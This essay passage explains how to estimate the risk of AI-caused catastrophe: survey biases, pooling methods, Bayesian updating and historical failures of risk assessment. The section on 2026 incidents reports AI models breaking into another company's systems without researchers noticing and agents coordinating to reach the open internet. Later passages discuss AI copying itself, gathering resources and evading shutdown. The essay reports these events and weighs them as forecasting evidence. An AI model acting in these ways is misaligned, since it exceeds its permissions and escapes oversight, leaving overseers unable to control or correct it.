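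The figure before the talk was probably high largely because of who attends an event with that title, and partly because of the added assumption. The rise afterwards is harder to interpret. Newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may have wanted to agree with a speaker who was in the room and running the survey. Either way, an opinion that moves by a whole range in an hour hasn't been tested much.

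Similar selection affects experts on existential risk. People who consider the danger negligible are unlikely to spend a career studying it, so specialists would probably give higher estimates than outsiders even if the arguments for the danger were weak. They would also give higher estimates if the arguments were strong and outsiders hadn't read them. The gap between specialists and outsiders therefore doesn't show which group is right.

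### Round numbers and modest answers

titotal describes an imaginary friend, Ed, who has to guess the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's modest answer about 700 times too high. He has confused not knowing the probability with the probability not being small.

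Some of the researchers who say 5% about AI may be doing the same. Others, unlike Ed, may have reasons to think the danger is real. A survey that collects only numbers mixes the two groups together.

People also prefer round numbers. Hanania, a political commentator, reports that in the December 2024 survey the median answer was 10%, with a quarter of the researchers giving 1% or less and a quarter giving 25% or more. When many people answer exactly 5% and many others exactly 10%, the median can jump from one to the other because a few people change their minds. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about an eighth, so the doubling is poor evidence that researchers became twice as worried.

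### Track records

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next few months or years. In the tournament, they put the probability of extinction at about an eighth of the experts' figure, so the best estimate depends heavily on whether their skill carries over to questions about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored some of the tournament's short-term forecasts of AI progress, and both groups had underestimated that progress. On four measures with results by mid-2025, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of those outcomes was an AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Kestin and Soares note that people on a forecasting website in 2021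 had expected it more than a decade later than it happened.

These errors count against only the part of the superforecasters' low estimate that depends on how fast AI improves. The short-term questions didn't test their judgement of what a superintelligence would do to people. If a superforecaster raised her probability that someone builds a superintelligence by 2100 from 20% to 80% and changed nothing else, her estimate would rise from 0.38% to 1.5%, which is still half the experts' 3%.

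Even a long and excellent record may be little evidence of a forecaster's skill with small probabilities. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AI doesn't cause extinction by 2100, a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009 and one of 0.38% will score almost zero. The difference is about the same as between forecasts of 60% and 60.1% for an event that happens. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten on every event with a probability below 3% and still rank among the best.

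*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of predictions about when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 have the same weakness.

### Combining five estimates

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. Pooling the surveys' and panels' answers would be a mistake, because they concern different events. Suppose instead that five people answered the same well-stated question with 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

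The mean is the sum divided by five, 13.2%. The median is the middle value, 5%. The geometric mean of odds requires converting each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 1/999, 1/99, 1/19, 1/9 and 1 for the five people. The product of these odds is about 1 in 16.9 million, and its fifth root is 1/27.9. Odds of 1 to 27.9 correspond to a probability of 1/28.9, or 3.5%.

The calculation uses odds because the geometric means of the probabilities themselves, 3.0% for catastrophe and 84.2% for no catastrophe, add up to 87% instead of 100%.

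The methods respond very differently when one person becomes more extreme:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| The highest rises to 99% | 23.0% | 5% | 8.2% |
| The lowest falls to one in a million | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |

The mean is the right way to combine the answers if one of the five people has the correct probability and there's no way to tell who, for the same reason that the insurer had to charge for the average risk of her ships. But the single answer of 50% contributes 10 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points, so if the person who gave it misread the question, most of the pooled estimate comes from that mistake.

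The median protects against that, so it suits large surveys in which some people answer carelessly. But it also ignores how strongly people disagree. The median here is 5%, and it would stay there even if the two people below it gave far lower answers and the two above it gave far higher ones.

The best argument for the geometric mean of odds is that when new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, the group gets the same answer whether it pools before or after updating. Suppose all five learn something that triples their odds of catastrophe. With the geometric mean, they get 9.7% in either order. With the ordinary mean, they get 31% if they pool first and 23% if they update first.

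Its weakness is that very low estimates dominate it, as very high ones dominate the mean. The change from 0.1% to one in a million cuts the result to about a quarter of its previous value, although the experiment with "1 in X" suggests that few people can tell those two probabilities apart by introspection. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled estimate zero regardless of the other answers, and if someone else says 100%, the result is undefined. Researchers' answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%, so anyone applying the method to them would first have to alter some of them.

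The choice should depend on why the five people disagree. If they hold rival theories, of which at most one can be right, the mean is the natural choice. If they share a theory and differ because each has guessed a little high or low, the median or the geometric mean will remove the noise better. Experts' estimates about AI seem to involve both kinds of disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, which suggests rival theories. The effects of wording and rounding suggest there is plenty of noise too.

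### When agreement is weak evidence

All these methods share a limitation. Suppose two engineers each think there is a 10% chance that a bridge is unsafe. Each then looks at a test result and raises their estimate to 50%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 50%.

If the engineers ran separate tests, 50% is far too low. Each test multiplied the odds by nine, from 1/9 (10%) to 1 (50%). Two independent tests multiply the odds by 81, which raises them to 9, or a probability of 90%. But if both engineers read the same report, there was only one test, and 50% is right. The correct answer depends on where their opinions came from, which we can't tell from the two numbers alone.

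The same problem affects large groups. If *n* people's errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand people are worth about two. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten. Adding people helps very little after that, because the error they share doesn't average out.

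People who estimate the risk from AI have read the same few books, reports and blogs. titotal imagines a well-known thinker who puts 5% in a report more or less at random. A few others start from that number, more people defer to them, and soon 5% is the moderate position. If the thinker had written 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead, and a later survey would find a consensus in either case.

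In a Delphi study, reading other people's reasons can help an expert discover that she misunderstood a definition or overlooked an argument, but it also makes her final answer less independent of theirs. Anonymity reduces the pressure to follow famous colleagues, but it can't stop everyone from being persuaded by the same bad argument. The first round is therefore better evidence of how many people reached a view separately, while the last round is better evidence of how well the view survives criticism.

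### Whether AI models add anything

Language models are an extreme case of shared sources, because companies train them on much the same text. Their answers vary far less than those of the people whose writing they learned from. In Kauk's study, the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the same range for the researchers in 2023 was 0% to 70%. The newer models agreed most closely.

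Kauk doubts that these answers are independent judgements. The models' training text may well have included AI Impacts' question and its results, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models had no web access and answered one English prompt. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models provide only as much information as two independent ones, and the true correlation may be higher. Their 10% estimate may be little more than a summary of what people have published, adjusted by what the companies taught the models to say about AI.

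Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical cheap model to 13.2% for a typical expensive one. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same best estimate but a range with a higher upper limit. These results may reflect better analysis of the danger, or just fuller recall of what worried people have written.

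AIRO requires more of its models, which have to look for evidence and forecast a defined event by a fixed date. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. That is a reason to take such models as seriously as superforecasters, but for both, skill at questions that are answered soon may not extend to forecasting catastrophes in 2050.

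The median forecast from AIRO's models for 2050 is 6%, three times the expert panel's 2%, so the models evidently didn't just copy the panel. Their forecasts also changed with assumptions about progress. Assuming that AI abilities would reach the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast by March 2027 raised the estimated risk by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. But all four models came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and even so their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their searches could also turn up the same published estimates that a human forecaster would find and, in time, one another's forecasts.

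Kauk suggests an experiment that could test whether models are judging the risk or repeating published estimates of it. A company could train a model on text with all those estimates removed, then ask the question again. If the answer stayed near 10%, copying the published figures would not explain it, though the training text would still include the arguments behind them. Until someone tries this, a forecaster learns more from the models' reasons than from their numbers. If those reasons reveal a fact or a flaw that she had overlooked, she can check it herself, and it doesn't matter how many other models were trained on the same text.

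## Revising the estimate as evidence arrives

However a forecaster has arrived at her estimate, she will have to change it when she learns something new. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change. If *C* is the catastrophe and *E* the evidence, the definition of conditional probability implies that

P(*C* | *E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E*).

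The same equation holds with "not *C*" in place of *C*. Dividing the first by the second removes P(*E*) and leaves a rule about odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the world is headed for catastrophe than if it isn't.

A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't changes the odds to 3 to 19, or a probability of 13.6%. If the evidence is only 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 1.2 to 19 and the probability 5.9%. Even frightening evidence leaves the estimate at 5% if it is equally likely either way.

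People who agree completely about the evidence can still reach very different estimates because they start from different probabilities. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of three raises an estimate of 0.1% to 0.3%, and an estimate of 50% to 75%.

Choosing the likelihood ratio is the hard part. A doctor can look up how often a test comes out positive in sick and in healthy people, but nobody can compare a set of worlds that ended in catastrophe with a set that didn't. Both probabilities in the ratio are therefore credences, and people who disagree about whether an event is alarming mostly disagree about those credences.

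### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test, its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. According to Insider.gr, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had coordinated to reach the open internet.

These incidents look like strong evidence to people who worry about misalignment. Much of their case had rested on theory, but in these incidents AI systems pursued aims their makers hadn't intended, against a real company, and the people in charge didn't notice at the time. The agents also cooperated, which suggests that using some AIs to guard others may be harder than hoped. If ordinary training reliably produced systems that stayed within their instructions, such incidents should be rare. Someone who reasons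 this way might put the probability of seeing them at 90% in worlds headed for catastrophe and 30% in the rest, a likelihood ratio of three.

On the opposing view, nearly everyone should have expected something like this, because a system trained to complete tasks will sometimes find a forbidden way to do so, even without any lasting desire for power. People discovered the intrusions, contained them and published what had happened. Breaking into a company's computers is also very far from running the world's mines and power stations. Someone who accepts all this might put the two chances at 96% and 80%, a ratio of 1.2.

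Much of this dispute disappears if we split "no catastrophe" into worlds where alignment is easy and worlds where it is hard but people cope. The table uses invented probabilities.

| World | Before the incidents | Chance of such incidents | After them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 47.5% | 30% | 23.2% |
| Alignment is hard, but people cope | 47.5% | 90% | 69.5% |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 90% | 7.3% |

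The incidents halve the probability that alignment is easy, so the worried side is right that they matter. But the probability of catastrophe rises only from 5% to 7.3%, because the incidents are equally likely in the other two worlds and don't help distinguish between them.

To tell which of those two worlds we are in, a forecaster needs evidence about how well people cope. People contained the intrusions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because today's systems can't survive without human help. Early incidents would probably be contained even in a world where a later one wasn't. A forecaster would learn more from whether developers prevent the next incidents, or at least notice them while they are happening.

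Several incidents also provide less evidence than they would if they were independent. If three companies each reported one, and the reports were conditionally independent with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, the combined ratio would be 3.4, which would raise a probability of 5% to 15%. But the companies train their systems in similar ways, so after the first report, the others were likely in any of the three worlds. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate followed within weeks, and to the extent that they were reactions to the same incidents, they shouldn't count as additional evidence either.

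### Evidence that was expected

A forecaster who expected such incidents should hardly move when they happen. Since "catastrophe and incidents" can't be more probable than "catastrophe", Bayes' rule implies

P(*C* | *E*) ≤ P(*C*) / P(*E*).

If a forecaster gave catastrophe a 5% probability and the incidents an 80% probability, seeing the incidents can't raise her estimate of catastrophe above 6.25%. If she had given the incidents only a 20% probability, her estimate could rise as high as 25%.

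The first forecaster isn't being complacent, because her 5% was already an average over futures with and without incidents, with most of the weight on futures with them. If the years had passed without any incidents, she would have had to lower her estimate, perhaps by a lot. With the chances of 96% and 80% from the sceptical case above, it would have fallen from 5% to 1%.

People can easily claim afterwards that they expected an event all along. A sceptic who said in 2025 that AI systems would never do such things can't now dismiss the incidents as unsurprising. If a pessimist put the probability of catastrophe at 90% partly because he was sure the incidents would happen, he has already counted them and can't treat them as new evidence.

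### What would change people's minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which events would bring the views of people worried and unworried about AI closer together. The institute recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism movement, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

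The estimates were for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes permanent disempowerment in which people live comfortably. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explains little of even this small convergence, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to politicians and the public starting to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

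Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. In the institute's tournament the year before, four months of discussion with incentives to share the best arguments hadn't materially moved either side (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

The participants then estimated how likely various events were by 2030, and how likely they would consider catastrophe if each one happened. These are some of the median answers, with the estimates after "no" calculated from the others.

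| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of it | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 23.8% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
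| | Sceptics | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |

The question about evaluators did most to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates. It covered METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and any similar project. The sceptics would multiply their estimate by ten if the answer was yes, but they gave that only a 1% chance. The concerned group thought a yes much likelier, and it would leave their median no higher than the original 25%. Some of them said a yes would slightly reassure them, because good evaluators would have caught the behaviour in time. The same reasoning applies to the 2026 incidents, although breaking into outside computers doesn't by itself meet all three parts of the question.

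Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants, pseudonymously called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, initially put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, the gap would narrow to about 19 points, almost entirely because Yael's estimate would fall. The pair's pooled forecast gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, so the expected future gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and report a reduction of 5.35%.

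The best question found would close about a twentieth of the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic, and other questions would widen it. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while most sceptics wouldn't change theirs at all.

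The sceptics' low starting point explains part of this. By the inequality above, someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise above 1%. The groups also disagreed about dates far beyond 2030. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Their probabilities for a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years were close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

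The study had only 22 participants, recruited because they disagreed, so it can't show how forecasters in general would react. Its conditional estimates are the participants' predictions of how they themselves would react, many of them made in ten minutes. The 5% is the effect of a single question, and several surprising answers together might have a much larger effect.

### Extrapolating from smaller harms

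A forecaster could study the many small accidents that AI causes and extrapolate to large ones, instead of waiting for a decisive event. The questions in the AIRO forecasts start at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. Harford mentions this as an attraction, because people can observe losses of that size and may learn from them about larger risks.

Insurers have a standard model for this. Accidents happen at random at some average rate, so that *N* of them occur in a given period, and each causes a loss *Z* drawn from the same distribution. The total loss is

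*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, with *n* = *N*.

The insurer estimates the accident rate from the number of past accidents and fits a curve to their sizes. It then estimates the chance of an enormous loss from the curve's tail, which extends beyond any loss on record.

The estimate depends heavily on the curve used to describe accident losses. Suppose one AI accident in ten costs more than $10 million. An exponential curve, the simplest choice, divides the chance of exceeding a given loss by ten for every $10 million added to that loss. A power law divides the chance by a fixed number each time the loss becomes ten times as large, and its exponent sets that number.

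| Curve | Over $10 million | Over $100 million | Over $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | practically zero |
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | 10% | 0.3% | 1 in 316 million |
| Power law, exponent 1 | 10% | 1% | 1 in a million |

A single $100 million accident would rule out the exponential curve. But a record of a hundred accidents could hardly distinguish the two power laws, which predict 0.3 and 1 accidents of that size, even though their predictions differ by a factor of more than 300 at a trillion dollars.

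More data would eventually settle the exponent, but not whether the largest catastrophes belong on the same curve. A town that has measured its river for a century can estimate the worst flood that rain is likely to cause. If somebody then builds a dam upstream, the old measurements can't help the town estimate the flood if the dam bursts. Most AI accidents so far have involved systems that fail or people misuse, while a takeover would require a system capable enough to defeat people trying to stop it. Permanent disempowerment might not appear in the record as a large loss, since it could happen without much death or damage.

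*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. An estimate based on past losses covers only the first group. Even the insurers' simple model requires a distribution of losses, which nobody can supply for an event without some idea of what could go wrong.

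Their remedy is for one group to write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters to estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. The groups repeat this, and decision-makers combine the results. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, at a particular street corner in Atlanta, in a south-westerly wind.

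Separating the groups should help, because an author who has spent weeks on a story may come to find it likely. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain pessimism as well as complacency, since an underwriter can give an implausible story a very low probability. But underwriters have no more experience of superintelligence than anyone else, so their numbers would be credences too. Each round also identifies some catastrophes that nobody had imagined, but nobody can tell how many remain.

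Engineers face the same difficulty. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 22 experts that mainly covered deliberate misuse of AI and some kinds of loss of control. They trace the standard method of quantified safety analysis to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which applied decomposition to serious accidents. The method works when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail, but nobody can do that for general-purpose AI, which people use for almost anything. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is.

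### Writing the updates down beforehand

A forecaster can guard against hindsight bias by deciding in advance which observations would change her estimate and by how much. For each observation, she needs a definition, a deadline, someone to judge whether it has happened, and its probability in worlds with and without catastrophe. The table shows an example for a forecaster whose current estimate of catastrophe is 5%, using invented probabilities and a deadline at the end of 2028.

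| Observation | Chance if catastrophe is coming | Chance if not | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI under test breaks into another outside system | 96% | 80% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| An AI copies itself to outside computers and evades shutdown for a week | 60% | 20% | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| A new method reliably reveals goals that a rival team has hidden in a model | 10% | 30% | 1.7% | 6.3% |

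In each row, the two possible estimates must average 5% when weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. For the second event, which she gives a 22% chance, 22% × 13.6% + 78% × 2.6% is about 5%. Someone whose estimate would move in the same direction whether or not an event happened has made a mistake. A pessimist makes it by treating every incident as a warning and every quiet year as proof that the AIs are hiding something. A sceptic makes it by being reassured both when there are no incidents and when people contain one.

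The same check works on other people's published estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to assume rapid AI progress, both optimists and pessimists roughly doubled their probabilities that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, as Insider.gr reports. A forecaster who would also double her estimate, and who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, must cut her estimate by a third if progress turns out slower.

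Finding good questions takes work. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which show how much the answer to each question would be expected to change their views. A question scores low on this measure if the event it asks about is very unlikely or would not change the forecaster's view. For example, in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the concerned group gave a 65% chance that researchers would publish at least four examples of AI models seeking things such as resources or self-preservation as a means to other goals. The typical member of each group would not have changed their estimate at all in response, and one participant remarked that such behaviour wasn't very difficult to demonstrate.

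A forecaster can't simply apply the rows of a table like this in sequence, because the events can be correlated. An AI that can evade shutdown for a week can probably also break into an outside system, so after the first event the second adds little evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists such correlations among the questions it left open. Jackson and colleagues describe handling them with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability for every combination of the events that influence it. When one event happens, a program recalculates the probabilities of all the others. Somebody still has to supply the initial probabilities, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. With only a few observations, a forecaster can instead estimate the probability of catastrophe directly for each combination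 of results; three yes-or-no questions, for example, have only eight combinations.

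## Allowing for the chance that the argument itself is wrong

Researchers fitted a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The blogger titotal extended the curve to an attack that would kill everyone, and got a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction in the next fifty years. He advises against taking this number seriously, because such extrapolations depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The chance that the extrapolation is wrong is far greater than 3 in a billion, so the calculation can't justify that much confidence that terrorists won't cause extinction.

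### The correction

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument about it is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

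A safety report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), because it can't fully allow for its own mistakes. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and the risk is 1% if it does. The total is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000010001,

or about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the report had claimed one in a trillion, the total would be practically the same.

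A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If an engineer miscalculates the strength of a bridge, the bridge will probably stand anyway. P(*X* | not *A*) is therefore the risk a person would estimate without the argument, and it may be low.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody knew that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave out something important even though the theory is right. The calculation may contain a slip, like the confusion of metric and imperial units that cost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999. If calculation errors are independent of the other two, the chance that the argument is sound is

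P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct).

If the theory has a 95% chance of being correct, the model 90% and the calculation 99%, the argument has about an 85% chance of being sound.

Most arguments have more than a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true share of flawed papers must be higher. Hospitals give the wrong dose in 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though a mistake can kill.

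The correction matters most for extreme probabilities. A small chance of error might raise a risk of 10% only to 10.001%, but it can multiply a risk of one in a billion many times over. The correction also lowers probabilities close to 100%. Ord and colleagues apply it to their own paper. In their example, allowing for a flaw in an argument raises a risk of one in a billion to about one in a million. Even if there were a 90% chance that their reasoning was wrong and the original figure should stand, the risk would still be about one in ten million.

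### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues on the American atomic bomb project that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world. Physicists knew how to compare the heat fusion would produce with the heat the air would lose as radiation, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, nevertheless dismissed the danger. He later said that he hadn't believed in it "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations (Nautilus, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*).

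Teller and two colleagues set out the case for safety in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they lacked data, and still found that the air would lose heat faster than fusion could supply it. They admitted a remote possibility of the reaction spreading in some more complicated way, and asked for further work.

The report contained no probability of catastrophe. In a 1959 interview, however, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of disaster had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003) writes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that he can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. He asked Bethe, who suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was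 far too large.

Bethe seems to have been right. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates and found them lower than Teller's team had assumed.

In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15. They understood the physics, but their calculation left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

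### Particle colliders

In 1999 some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Nobody had observed one, and theorists had good reasons to doubt that dangerous ones could exist. But their models gave widely different predictions, so safety reviewers also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays produce similar collisions all the time, yet the Moon has survived for billions of years and stars don't explode as often as they would if dangerous strangelets were common.

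One team used observations of stars to conclude that the risk was below 1 in 500 million per year of operation. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) also discusses this bound. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the claimed bound.

Kent found mistakes in how both this team and another presented their results. The first team said its bound meant the collider could safely run for 500 million years, though the bound did not rule out the Earth's destruction in that time. The second described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such reassurances, the second team withdrew them and said that it relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent's earlier *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet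 production at RHIC* points out that researchers ordinarily ignore ideas with a 1% chance of being right, but that even a one in a million chance of error is alarming when the Earth is at stake.

The argument also ignored the anthropic shadow, the catastrophes missing from the record because they would have left no one to observe them. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. After correcting for it, they estimated a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held despite the flaw in the argument.

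The review of black holes at CERN's larger collider near Geneva guarded better against error. It argued that black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't could not shed their electric charge, and that if both claims were false, existing stars would already have shown the danger. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the review, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support that figure, even if the collider is perfectly safe.

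### The 1975 reactor study

The Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues treat as the origin of quantified safety analysis, concerned a machine that people had designed and understood. Failure records existed for pumps, valves and pipes, although no large commercial reactor had yet melted down. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, traced the combinations of failures that could melt a reactor's core, multiplied their probabilities, and put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from a hundred reactors with that from meteorites.

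In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the team's probabilities were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments, and about half of one reactor's core melted.

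By then, American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 400 to 500 years. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a melted core in that time was 2% to 2.5%. One accident can't prove that the estimate was too low, but the accident is considerably less surprising if it was. Other parts of the study were more accurate. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important dangers. They had also predicted that most meltdowns would harm few people, and Three Mile Island did release little radiation.

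### The Space Shuttle

NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman noted in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. In the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA official instead gives the agency's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000.

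There was plenty of evidence about how rockets fail. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. He thought a mature design might lower the rate to 1 in 50, and special care to a little below 1 in 100. The managers replied that a crewed flight had to be much safer, but Feynman thought they might mean only that it ought to be. Will Willoughby, formerly NASA's head of reliability, dismissed the statistical approach, telling IEEE Spectrum that "statistics don't count for anything" (*The Challenger Disaster*, 1989).

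Hot gas had also eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's rockets on earlier flights. The damage had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a warning that nobody fully understood them. He compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

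In January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart on the shuttle program's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of a loss within 25 flights would have been 0.025%. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 22%. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report of a later NASA analysis, which put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If that is right, even the engineers' estimate was too low by a factor of about ten. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

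### What remains when the argument fails

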